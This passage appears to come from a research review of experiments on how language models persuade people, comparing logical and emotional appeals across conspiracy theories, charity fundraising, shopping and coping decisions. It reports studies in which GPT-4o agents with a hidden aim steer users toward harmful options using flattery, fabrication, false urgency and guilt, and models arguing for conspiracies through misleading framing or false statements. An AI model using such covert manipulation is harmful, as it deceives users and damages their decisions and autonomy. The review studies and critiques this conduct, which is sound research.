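Facts can also persuade people of things that are false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reversed the method and had models argue for conspiracy theories. Instructing the models to use only accurate information made them less effective, partly because some then argued against the theory. When they did argue for it, people's belief in it still rose. They emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, and put true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. On the puzzles, models defending a wrong answer rarely did this and instead made false statements in most conversations.

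The averages also don't show that some people kept their beliefs. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes Brown and colleagues' (2026) reanalysis of the 2024 transcripts, which combined statistical modelling with a close reading of what people wrote. Resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some of them dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another wouldn't accept official government sources as proof of transparency.

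This fits poorly with the machine heuristic, which predicts that these people would find the machine impartial, because they treated it as credulous. It also suggests a limit to logical appeals, which need premises that the listener accepts. A believer who distrusts the government has little reason to be persuaded by a government report, however well it answers the question.

Belief can fall on average even if people in some transcripts resist. In the 2026 follow-up, people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview still lowered their belief by 8 points in the versions that used evidence. Across three pooled experiments, people with more trust in AI changed their minds more, but people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) still moved by nearly 11 points.

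### Climate claims without a chatbot

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Nohlen, 2026) tested the effect of adding persuasion techniques to factual claims, without using a chatbot. A representative sample of 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland read true and false statements about climate change. The seven techniques included loaded language, name-calling, appeals to authority and the black-and-white fallacy, which presents two options as if there were no others.

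Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, mainly with true claims. Name-calling and clichés that shut down discussion reduced agreement with both true and false claims. This may be because a sound claim looks less trustworthy when it reads like propaganda. If so, a chatbot could make climate facts less convincing by adding heated language.

Nohlen also found that two techniques, the black-and-white fallacy and appeals to authority, raised agreement with falsehoods relative to agreement with true statements. A relative increase can come from higher agreement with falsehoods or lower agreement with true statements. For example, agreement with a false claim could stay at 40% while agreement with a true one fell from 70% to 60%.

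The seven techniques include emotional appeals such as loaded language, bad reasoning such as the black-and-white fallacy, and credibility appeals such as the appeal to authority. The experiment is therefore better evidence against adding these techniques to a true claim than against emotion in general. Static text also gives people no chance to ask a question or object, and on the puzzles the truth had an advantage only in conversation.

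### Whether logic wins

On disputed facts such as conspiracy theories, the evidence favours logical appeals. A model had about 65% less effect when it used stories and sympathy instead of facts and reasons. The answer is less certain for puzzles because Jones and colleagues didn't compare an assistant that gave reasons with one that appealed to emotion. Reasons probably explain much of the difference between the effects of a conversation and a hint, but flattery could explain some of it.

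The jelly-bean robots' emotional plea beat a logical strategy on an objective task. This result is less of an exception than it seems, because the logical strategy didn't help people check the number any more than a hint alone would have. An assistant that explained how to estimate the number of beans from the size of the jar would have been a fairer test of logic.

None of this shows that logic has a bigger advantage on objective questions than on subjective ones. Removing facts and reasons cut the persuasive effect by 59% among Canadian voters, 78% among Polish voters, and 65% for conspiracy theories. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and participants, and the conspiracy study replaced the facts with stronger emotional content. Still, removing the facts seems to have reduced persuasion about as much on the choice of a candidate, which depends on values, as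 on factual questions such as why a building collapsed.

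## Donations, money and personal decisions

A chatbot can improve someone's opinion of a charity without persuading them to donate. Some experiments with language models have therefore measured choices, such as how much to give, which product to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. In the experiments below, the money was virtual or the situation was made up, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

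### A picture before the request

In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people in Britain and the European Union chatted with GPT-4o for three minutes. The model asked them to donate to an invented wildlife charity, using either an optimistic or a pessimistic tone. Before the chat, a third of the participants saw an AI-generated picture of a polar bear with two cubs in a peaceful setting, a third saw a similar family in distress, and a third saw no picture. After the chat, everyone decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

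The distressing picture brought in the least money, and people who saw no picture gave significantly more than those who saw it (p = .01), which suggests that arousing pity isn't enough to raise donations. When the two pictures were analyzed together, seeing one lowered the average gift by €0.97 (p = .02).

In a separate test, people rated the peaceful picture 8.8 out of 9 for pleasantness and the distressing one 1.7, so both were strong enough to arouse feelings. But people who saw either picture reported less empathy for the cause than people who saw none. In Genç and colleagues' analysis, the lower empathy accounts for about half of the drop in giving. They measured empathy after the donation, though, so people who had given little may have reported less empathy to justify their decision.

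Participants may have felt that the picture was trying to manipulate them. They may also have been tired of polar bears, which often appear in environmental campaigns, or have imagined something more moving when they had no picture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used only one picture of each kind, so it is weak evidence about distressing pictures in general.

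The optimistic agent put people in a better mood than the pessimistic one, and they found it more trustworthy and competent and felt closer to it. They gave it €5.42 on average and the pessimistic agent €4.82, but the difference wasn't significant (p = .08). A chatbot can therefore get clearly better ratings without clearly raising more money. This is a reason to doubt fundraising advice based on ratings, such as that drawn from the scripted animal-shelter chatbot.

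### Eight fundraisers

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the 2025 experiment, which varied the tone of the request, and added a comparison of emotional and logical appeals. It randomly assigned 360 people to one of eight versions of a GPT-4o fundraiser called Alex. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The emotional versions were told to use personal stories and express raw grief or joy, and the rational ones to use statistics and research. The charity was again fictional, so Alex had to make up the stories and the statistics. Replies had to stay under 50 words, and the chat again lasted three minutes.

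The researchers conclude that the agents' overall personality did not affect people's decisions, but also that people tended to give more to pessimistic agents. These conclusions, which sound contradictory, come from different tests on the same donations. Each test ranks all the donations and produces a number that is larger when the groups' ranks differ more.

| Comparison | Test result | Result needed for significance at .05 | p |
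|---|---|---|---|
| All eight agents | 12.95 | 14.07 | .07 |
| Optimistic or pessimistic | 3.73 | 3.84 | .05 |
| Emotional or rational | 2.01 | 3.84 | .16 |
| Authoritative or submissive | 0.17 | 3.84 | .68 |

The first test checks for any difference among eight groups of about 45 people. Eight groups differ more by chance than two do, so the result must be higher to be significant. The second test combines the groups into 182 people with optimistic agents and 178 with pessimistic ones, which makes it better at detecting an effect of pessimism. So pessimism could have an effect even if the test of all eight agents shows no significant difference.

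But neither result here is statistically significant. The p-value for pessimism is .053 before rounding, and it comes from one of three such comparisons, which raises the chance of a fluke. At one point in their discussion, the researchers write that people gave "significantly more" to pessimistic agents, which overstates the result.

The 2025 experiment is another reason for doubt. Its result for optimism is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the 2026 result for pessimism is about 1.9 in the opposite direction, so their average is almost zero. But the prompts differed, and the later pessimistic agents were told never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death, so extreme gloom could still have a real effect.

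Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve the bad mood that the pessimistic agents put them in. But people who reported a better mood gave more, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. The explanation could still be right, because participants rated their mood after donating, and giving may have cheered them up. Measuring mood both before and after donating would help settle the question.

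Donations didn't differ significantly between agents that used emotional appeals and agents that used rational ones (third row of the table, the most relevant to comparing logic with emotion). The effect of the type of appeal also didn't depend significantly on the agent's optimism or authority. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If gifts varied as much as they did in 2025, with a standard deviation of about €3.60, the difference between the emotional and rational agents has a standard error of about €0.38. The true difference would then have to be about €1.06, a fifth of the average gift in 2025, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

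The type of appeal did affect what people thought of the agent. They rated rational agents 0.36 points higher for competence, and each one-point increase in competence was associated with €0.92 more in donations. If that association were entirely causal, the rational style would raise donations by 0.36 × €0.92, or about €0.33, through competence alone. Detecting an effect that small would take about 3,700 people. But the association may not be causal, because people also rated pessimistic agents 0.37 points lower for competence and didn't give them less money.

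Empathy for the charity's cause was the best predictor of giving, but the emotional agents didn't create more of it than the rational agents did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of emotional language than about the effect of compassion. A three-minute chat in short replies may not give a story enough time to move anyone. It also limits how many facts an agent can present, so the rational agents couldn't make the long series of claims that seems to help chatbots in political conversations.

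The rational agents also conveyed some emotion. In a separate check with 193 people, about 82% recognised the optimistic rational agents as rational, but only 49% recognised the pessimistic authoritative one and 38% the pessimistic submissive one. The rational agents' texts contained more numbers than the emotional agents' texts, but a statistic about dying animals can seem like an emotional appeal.

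A cleaner experiment would include a rational agent with a neutral tone and another agent that didn't ask for money. Without the second, neither of these studies can show that any of the agents raised donations at all. The Save the Children experiment used real money and included a neutral conversation for comparison. Presenting facts raised donations there, but the experiment had no emotional agent. None of the three experiments can show which appeal raises more money, or whether either works better on donations than on questions with a correct answer.

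### Shopping and coping

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did vary the type of decision. They randomly assigned 233 people to either financial or emotional decisions and to one of three GPT-4o agents. In the financial scenarios, participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop. The emotional scenarios were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

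The researchers designed one of the four options in every scenario to be the best. In the financial scenarios, the best option met the shopper's stated needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an overpriced one with needless features, and one with a low initial price but lasting subscription costs. In the emotional scenarios, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

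The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The second agent had a hidden aim of steering the user to a particular harmful option. Its prompt offered 100 points for success, 50 if the user chose another harmful option, and none if the user chose the best one. The third agent had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology research. All three received a summary of the user's personality.

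Participants rated each option out of 10, discussed the scenario with the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice. A harmful shift was a move from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| Agent | Financial: harmful shift | Financial: shift to the best option | Emotional: harmful shift | Emotional: shift to the best option |
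|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The study's abstract gives different figures for harmful shifts in financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden-aim agent, but its results section and detailed tables agree on the ones above.)

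The hidden aim greatly increased harmful shifts in both financial and emotional decisions. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. Without being asked, 28.9% of people who made financial decisions with the third agent mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them, compared with 9.8% of those who made emotional decisions. Each group had only about 40 people, so the gap is uncertain. It may arise because people expect a sales pitch when they shop but not when they ask about a friend.

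Averaged over the three agents, harmful shifts were more common in financial decisions (49.4%) than in emotional ones (32.2%). Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trusted the AI's apparent objectivity on questions about prices and products, as the machine heuristic would predict. But the neutral agent's results already show much of this difference, and no one had told that agent to mislead people. To find out whether people were easier to manipulate on financial decisions, the neutral agent's results have to be subtracted in each domain:

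(61.4 − 28.3) − (42.3 − 12.8) = 33.1 − 29.5 = 3.6 percentage points.

For the agent with the list of strategies, the same calculation gives 2.6 points. The standard error of the first figure is about 8 points if every decision is independent, and probably larger because each person made three decisions. So people made more harmful shifts on financial decisions whichever agent they talked to, but there is no good evidence that the hidden aim had a more harmful effect on those decisions.

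The scenarios may explain the overall difference. Before the conversation, participants rated the best option above the one the manipulative agents promoted by an average of about 0.7 points in the financial scenarios and 1.2 in the emotional ones, so a smaller shift was enough to change a financial choice. In the financial scenarios, participants also had to compare prices, features and reviews across unfamiliar products, whereas many people may already know that blaming themselves for a friend's anger is a bad idea.

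The two domains also don't closely match the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. The researchers chose a best option in advance for both. Participants in the emotional scenarios were imagining someone else's problem, so their own feelings may have had little effect on their answers.

The third agent did use different strategies in the two domains. The table shows the share of its replies that used each main strategy.

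| Strategy | What it involves | Financial | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure induction | Linking the target option with feeling good | 29.8% | 45.8% |
| Diversion | Drawing attention away from a drawback | 23.1% | 14.4% |
| Justification | Presenting a drawback as a benefit | 15.8% | 8.8% |
| Charm | Praise and flattery | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Fabrication | Inventing evidence or agreement | 3.9% | 1.9% |
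| Urgency | Inventing time pressure | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Guilt trip | Making the user feel responsible | 2.4% | 5.1% |

Pleasure induction and guilt trips are emotional appeals, and together they made up about half of the replies on emotional decisions and a third on financial ones. Justification and fabrication are closer to logical appeals, since they offer reasons or evidence, even if bad ones. Together they made up 11% of the replies on emotional decisions and about 20% on financial ones. As one might expect, GPT-4o therefore used more emotional appeals on emotional decisions and more logical appeals on financial ones. But pleasure induction was its most common strategy even on financial decisions.

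This is evidence of what GPT-4o does when it tries to manipulate people, which may reflect what human writers think is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the strategies worked. The researchers assigned the agents at random, but the model chose its strategies and could adapt them to the scenario, the listener's personality and the conversation so far. If people who received more pleasure induction made more harmful shifts, the strategy might have caused them, or the model might have used it more with people who were already tempted by the bad option.

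Comparing the domains doesn't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of the scenarios, because both changed together. If people resisted more in the emotional scenarios, it could be because pleasure induction is weaker than justification, or because the best option was easier to recognise. The experiment would need agents that used only pleasure induction and agents that used only justification, randomly assigned within each domain.

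Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics made little difference to people's choices. In the emotional scenarios, the average rating of the target option rose by 1.4 points with the agent that had only a hidden aim and by 0.6 with the agent that also had the list. In the financial scenarios, the rises were 1.5 and 1.7 points, respectively. Final ratings didn't differ significantly between the two agents in either domain. The tactics may still be effective, because the agent without the list could have used them on its own.

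### Warmth with the same arguments

In Jones and colleagues' conversations about puzzles, flattery in the opening message was associated with success, but the models chose when to flatter people. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) assigned a warm style at random while keeping the arguments the same.

The 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that used prepared counterarguments to suggest that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers had written the dispute as a matter of opinion, so neither side had the correct answer.

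The warm assistant added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". Some assistants also contextualised their explanations with analogies and terms from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The table shows by how many points people's confidence in the experts fell.

| | Standard explanation | Contextualised explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

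The plain assistant reduced confidence the most. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone made it less persuasive by 7 to 8 points, and both reductions were statistically significant. With both added, it was about 3 points less persuasive than the plain assistant, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is a difference of differences, like the one needed to compare appeals across tasks. Warmth changed the assistant's effect by 8.2 − 4.4 = 3.8 points with contextualisation and by 4.0 − 11.5 = −7.5 points without it, so the difference is 11.3 points. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Yazan and colleagues estimate it at 11.7 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 21.1. The interval includes effects too small to matter much, and the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design a chatbot.

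The researchers suggest that praise or personal references may have revealed that the assistant was trying to persuade, and that emojis may have made it seem less competent. They also suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant but seem odd from a neutral one. That could explain why the combination did better than contextualisation alone, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

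Averaged over both kinds of explanation, warmth reduced persuasion by 1.9 points, with an interval from a 6.5-point reduction to a 2.8-point increase, so there is no sign that it helped overall. This slightly weakens the case that flattery persuades people, but the experiment is an imperfect test because the researchers gave participants the questions to ask. "Great question" is a weak compliment to someone who didn't write the question. The puzzle conversations included more personal praise, such as compliments on the participant's intelligence.

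*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested 108 participants on more personal dilemmas. It found no significant effect of a chatbot's warmth on whether participants followed its advice, but they didn't perceive the chatbot that was meant to be warm as any warmer.

The decisions about the flood budget barely depended on the assistant's style. Depending on the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Among those who had first rejected it, only 9.5% changed to approval. People who lost about 4 points of confidence in the experts were thus nearly as likely to abandon the experts' advice as people who lost 11. A yes-or-no choice misses shifts in opinion that are too small to change someone's answer. But as with the petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' research, a style that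 looked more persuasive on an attitude scale had no detectable advantage when people had to decide.

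## What conversation transcripts show

Researchers can also study persuasion by labelling the appeals in existing text. These labels are good evidence of which appeals a persuader uses, but much weaker evidence of which appeals work, because persuaders often choose what to say next based on how the listener is reacting.

### The appeals that models choose

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in conversations where the user had not asked to be persuaded. They took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. A language model simulated the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. They then compared 7,657 of the audited models' replies with 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts.

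Nearly all of the models' replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of the human comments. Logical appeals differed most, appearing in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments.

| Technique | How much more often models used it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Logical appeal | +46.3 |
| Framing (presenting the matter in a favourable light) | +29.4 |
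| Asking the user to reflect | +18.6 |
| Evidence | +11.2 |
| Encouragement | +9.1 |
| Testimony from non-experts | −7.8 |
| Negative emotion | −10.3 |

Some of this gap is probably due to length, since a chatbot's reply can be several paragraphs long and a Reddit comment may be a single line. But length can't explain why people used negative emotion and personal testimony more often than the models. People also sometimes used time pressure and threats, which were rare or absent in the models' replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the audited models, produced the labels. Real users also may not behave like simulated ones.

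The models adapted to the subject. Logical appeals appeared in 82% of replies on the explanation forum's questions, 78% on marketing and 76% on politics. If the four forums contributed equal numbers of replies, the overall average implies about 40% for mental health, where encouragement was the most common technique (53%). The models therefore used less logic on the most personal subject, broadly in line with the matching hypothesis. The user's style made less difference, and logical appeals remained the most common technique even when the user was venting.

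When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77% of replies, while invitations to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. This may help explain why, in the British political experiments, a model with no particular strategy did nearly as well as one told to provide information, since it was probably giving plenty of reasons anyway.

A model told to use one kind of appeal also uses language associated with the other. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) told 12 models, now old, to use either rational or emotional arguments on topics such as abortion and the death penalty. They then used a program to count the words in the responses by psychological category. The emotional prompts produced more emotional words, as expected, but they also produced more of most kinds of words that the program treats as signs of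 thinking, including words for insight, certainty and doubt. Words about causes were the main exception. Angry words were more common with the rational prompts.

The researchers conclude that emotional prompts can produce complex rational arguments, but word counts are weak evidence for this. "Think how you would feel if you knew he was innocent" has several words about thinking but gives no reason to believe the man is innocent. A text can also mention anger without being intended to make the reader angry.

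Four judges also labelled 517 of the answers. With rational prompts, the models mostly appealed to authority and to what other people do or believe. With emotional prompts, they appealed to liking, to consistency with a person's earlier commitments, and to what other people do or believe. An experiment that compares "rational" and "emotional" prompts may therefore also be comparing appeals to authority with appeals to liking. The study didn't test whether either kind of answer changed anyone's mind.

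### Guilt and donations

To study whether persuasion succeeds, researchers need transcripts with a recorded outcome. The best-known collection is PersuasionForGood, Wang and colleagues' set of 1,017 dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to donate. The researchers assigned the roles at random and gave the persuaders tips on strategy, but the persuaders decided what to say. In the end, 54% of the listeners donated.

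Wang and colleagues labelled 300 of the dialogues by hand. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, used three language models to label all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns with 41 strategies in 11 categories. Together, the categories predicted very little, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.015. This means, roughly, that knowing which categories a persuader used improved predictions of who would give by 1.5%. No single category was significantly associated with giving after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This is partly because a typical dialogue contained four or five strategies, so most persuaders used some of the same ones.

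Appealing to guilt was the one strategy that stood out. Persuaders succeeded in only 32.7% of the 104 dialogues where they tried to make the listener feel guilty, compared with 56.0% of the others. In a typical case, a persuader said that children were dying of hunger every minute, then asked, "Don't you want to help stop that?" The gap was about 23 percentage points whichever model did the labelling, although only 16 dialogues got the guilt label from all three.

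Persuaders may use guilt as a last resort on listeners who keep making excuses, since they have no need for it when a listener agrees at once. A lower rate of giving after guilt appeals therefore doesn't show that guilt puts people off. Suppose that 100 keen listeners each have an 80% chance of giving, 100 reluctant ones each have a 30% chance, and guilt has no effect on anyone. If persuaders use guilt on 10 of the keen listeners and 50 of the reluctant ones, we would expect about 38% of the listeners who hear a guilt appeal to give, compared with about 62% of the rest.

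| Listeners | Heard a guilt appeal | Of these, gave | Heard none | Of these, gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 10 | 8 | 90 | 72 |
| Reluctant | 50 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| All | 60 | 23 (38%) | 140 | 87 (62%) |

Guilt seems to lower the donation rate by 24 points, about as much as in the real dialogues, even though it has no effect on giving. If guilt raised every listener's chance of giving by 5 points, it would still seem to lower the rate by 19 points.

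The timing of guilt appeals in the real dialogues suggests that something like this happened. The donation rate was 45.9% when the first guilt appeal came early in the conversation, 34.3% when it came in the middle and 15.6% when it came late. Only the late figure differed significantly from the rate in dialogues without guilt appeals. The early figure comes from 37 dialogues, so the 10-point gap between it and the rate without guilt appeals could easily be chance. Even an early guilt appeal may be a response to an unenthusiastic first reply.

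Petrova and colleagues also adjusted for how positive and interested the listener sounded. Their unadjusted figures imply an odds ratio of 0.38 for guilt. In a model that also included mood, interest and reciprocity, it was 0.60, closer to no effect but still statistically significant (p = .029). However, they averaged mood and interest over the whole conversation, including the part after the guilt appeal. If guilt put listeners in a worse mood, adjusting for mood hides some of the harm it did. The adjustment also doesn't fully remove the distortion caused by listeners' reluctance if the labels missed some of it. So the true effect could be on either side of 0.60. Comparing the listener's mood just before and just after the guilt appeal would be more informative.

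The same problem can make an appeal look more effective than it is. Listeners donated in 72.2% of dialogues where the persuader used reciprocity, such as an offer to match the gift, and in 52.2% of the others. The paper's example is "That's great! Every bit helps, I will match your donation myself", which sounds like a reply to someone who has already agreed to give.

Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis of 252 dialogues found that only one strategy, giving information about how to donate, was significantly associated with donations. Persuaders tended to give this information late in the conversation. In the paper's sample dialogue, the listener asks about payment, and the persuader answers that the money will come out of the listener's pay. A person who asks how to pay is probably more likely to give than one who doesn't, whatever the answer.

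None of the randomised chatbot experiments described earlier isolated guilt. In the closest one, people gave less after seeing a distressing picture of polar bears than after seeing no picture. Guilt may therefore reduce giving, but 23 points is probably an overestimate. The donation dialogues also give weak support to logical appeals. Dialogues with rational appeals had somewhat better odds of a donation (odds ratio 1.36, p = .018) when Petrova and colleagues analysed the categories together. This fits the randomised experiment in which an AI raised money for the same charity, Save the Children, by presenting facts.

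### Winning and losing replies to the same post

One way to reduce the distortion is to look at replies written before the listener could respond to them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) did this with ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers formed 3,016 pairs, each matching a reply that had earned a delta with a reply to the same post that hadn't. Both replies in a pair addressed the same person, so a difference between keen and reluctant listeners can't explain why only one succeeded.

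GPT-5.1 labelled each reply for logos, pathos and ethos. Eight other models then played the poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. The last column averages their judgments.

| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | Changed the poster's view | Changed the view, according to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos only | 1.0% | 41.67% | 24.34% |
| Ethos only | 0.2% | 30.77% | 29.65% |
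| All three | 15.2% | 57.08% | 65.93% |

The researchers built the dataset so that half of its replies were successful, so the 41.67% success rate for purely emotional replies only shows that they did somewhat worse than average, not that an emotional reply persuades two people in five. Even that difference is uncertain, because the rate is based on about 60 replies and has a standard error of about 6 points. The 50% average implies that replies combining logic with at most one other appeal succeeded about 49% of the time.

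The success of replies with all three appeals is less likely to be due to chance, because there were about 900 of them. But combining the appeals may have little to do with that success. Longer replies were more successful, and length was the strongest predictor among the nine text features that Chen and colleagues tested. A long reply has more room for a statistic, a story and a mention of the writer's job, but also for more arguments. The success rates in the table are not adjusted for length. Another possible explanation is that skilled writers both use more kinds of appeal and argue better.

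The models judged purely emotional replies to be less persuasive than people did, so researchers who use models as stand-ins for human listeners could underestimate how well emotional appeals work. The models were poor judges in general. Their agreement with the posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the posts by type of claim, which is similar to separating objective from subjective tasks. Claims of fact, such as whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, made up 28.0% of the posts, claims of value 44.7% and claims about policy 27.3%. The human success rate can't be used to compare these types because each pair contains one winner and one loser on the same post, which makes the rate exactly 50% for every type. Comparing how well each appeal did within each type would be more useful, but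 the researchers analysed appeals and claims separately. They found only that the models' agreement with people didn't vary noticeably with the type of claim.

The same data could support a rough test of whether adding emotion to logic goes with more success on values than on facts. Roughly 2,470 replies used logic alone and 1,560 combined it with emotion. If each kind is spread proportionally across the types of claim, the gap in success between the two kinds of reply would have to differ by about 11 points between facts and values for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Purely emotional replies are too rare to include, since only about 17 of them would be answers to factual claims. The test wouldn't show that emotion caused any difference, and posters who visit a forum to have their views challenged may be unusually receptive to argument.

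### Following beliefs through a conversation

Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 try to change people's minds about mostly subjective claims, such as "Social media are making people stupid." People rated their belief after every message from GPT-5, not just at the end of the conversation. The researchers grouped 84 of them by how their beliefs changed and found two groups of similar size. One group's beliefs barely changed, while the other's changed a lot at first and then moved partway back. Messages with more pathos were more common in the second group's conversations.

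In a separate analysis of 32 conversations, neither pathos nor logos had a clear association with the total change in belief. Ethos was associated with less persuasion (p = .048), as it was in 750 debates from an earlier study. But in the 32 conversations, the estimate for logos (−0.091, p = .11) was almost as negative as the one for ethos (−0.097). There is therefore no good evidence that the two appeals differed, and the result is not a clear reason to avoid citing experts in particular.

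The analysis also averages each appeal over the whole conversation, which loses the main advantage of measuring belief after every message. Researchers could instead compare people who held the same belief just before a message and see how far each kind of message moved them. This would reduce the distortion from a persuader changing tactics when the listener resists, though GPT-5 could still be responding to something in the listener's replies that the belief rating doesn't reflect. Moore and colleagues describe their analysis of rhetoric as exploratory.

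The lack of a clear result for logos doesn't contradict the British experiments, where the information prompt beat the basic one by only about 2.3 points. An analysis of 32 conversations is almost certainly too small to detect an effect of that size. If GPT-5 gave reasons in nearly all its messages, there would also have been few conversations without logical appeals to compare with the rest.

### Stories that people find persuasive

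In a small debate study, personal stories seemed more persuasive than logical appeals. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 people who debated GPT-4o on one of 50 controversial topics for at least ten minutes. Their opinions changed slightly more than those of a control group who read an opposing statement, but the difference wasn't significant. The 73 debaters who changed their opinions rated 50% of the chatbot's messages with a personal story as persuasive, compared with 34% of those with a logical appeal.

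This appears to conflict with the British experiments, where the storytelling prompt did worse than the information prompt. But the messages labelled as personal stories drew on what the user had told GPT-4o, and people may find their own experience convincing. In the paper's example, the participant rated such a message as persuasive but then kept their original view.

The results differ when the measure is a change of stance during the conversation. Messages that asked about sources or organisations were followed by a change 83% of the time, compared with 50% for logical appeals. In one debate about checking users' ages online, the chatbot asked what the participant would want from an independent organisation doing the checks. The participant listed some conditions and moved towards supporting the checks. The question may have changed the participant's mind, or the chatbot may have asked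 it because the participant already seemed open to a compromise.

The analysis leaves out everyone whose opinion stayed the same, which makes these percentages even harder to interpret. Suppose the chatbot asked 50 people a certain question and 45 of them kept their opinions. The analysis would include only the other five, and if four of them changed their stance after being asked, the question would appear to work 80% of the time.

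An association found in transcripts may also disappear when researchers assign the appeal at random. Flattery was associated with success in the puzzle conversations, but warmth and mild praise didn't help overall when researchers assigned them at random in the flood-barrier experiment.

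## When an appeal becomes manipulation

A designer who knows which appeal persuades people still has to decide whether it is fair to use. The main definitions of manipulation don't support the common assumption that logical appeals are benign and emotional ones manipulative, and the experimental evidence is mixed.

### What makes influence manipulative

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as changing people's beliefs or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making, so a false statistic can be as manipulative as a guilt trip.

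They also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy even if the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion doesn't, but its outcome can still be harmful. For example, someone might follow sound nutritional advice and serve a child a meal that the child turns out to be allergic to.

Philosophers disagree about what all cases of manipulation have in common. On one account, manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal image would. Taken literally, this covers very little of what chatbots do, because a guilt trip, for example, works only if a person reads and understands it. El-Sayed and colleagues use a wider definition from the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, which also includes influence that counters reason by arousing feelings or desires that conflict with a person's considered judgment.

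Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. Noggle holds that a manipulator induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion like guilt over something that isn't the person's fault. Still others see manipulation as pressure that falls short of force, such as nagging or threatening to withdraw affection. This account better explains cases where nobody is fooled, such as when people know a friend is guilt-tripping them and still give in.

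Many accounts also require manipulation to be covert. Klenk rejects this requirement and argues that manipulators are careless about whether their influence shows people good reasons. In the British political experiments with chatbots, a reward model picked whichever reply it predicted would change the most minds. On Klenk's view, choosing replies this way is careless even if most of them are true.

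### Four messages

Suppose a clinic's chatbot is urging a 70-year-old man to have a flu vaccine that would lower his risk of going to hospital with flu this winter from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. He spends Sundays with his granddaughter, who is having chemotherapy.

| Kind of message | Invented message | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| True facts | "Flu puts about 4 in 1,000 unvaccinated people your age in hospital each winter, and 2 in 1,000 vaccinated people. You may get a sore arm." | No |
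| Selective facts | "This vaccine cuts your risk of going to hospital with flu by half." | Yes, if the clinic chose the wording to mislead |
| Fitting emotion | "Flu is dangerous for your granddaughter at the moment. It would be natural to worry about bringing it with you on Sunday." | No |
| Emotional pressure | "I lie awake thinking about you both. If she dies this winter, how will you live with yourself?" | Yes |

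The selective message is literally true. But a man who doesn't know his starting risk may imagine a fall from, say, 40% to 20%, and if the clinic was counting on that, it tricked him. This case is hard to explain with the bypassing account, because the man reasons well from what he has read. A falsehood, such as "vaccinated people never go to hospital with flu", would be an easier case.

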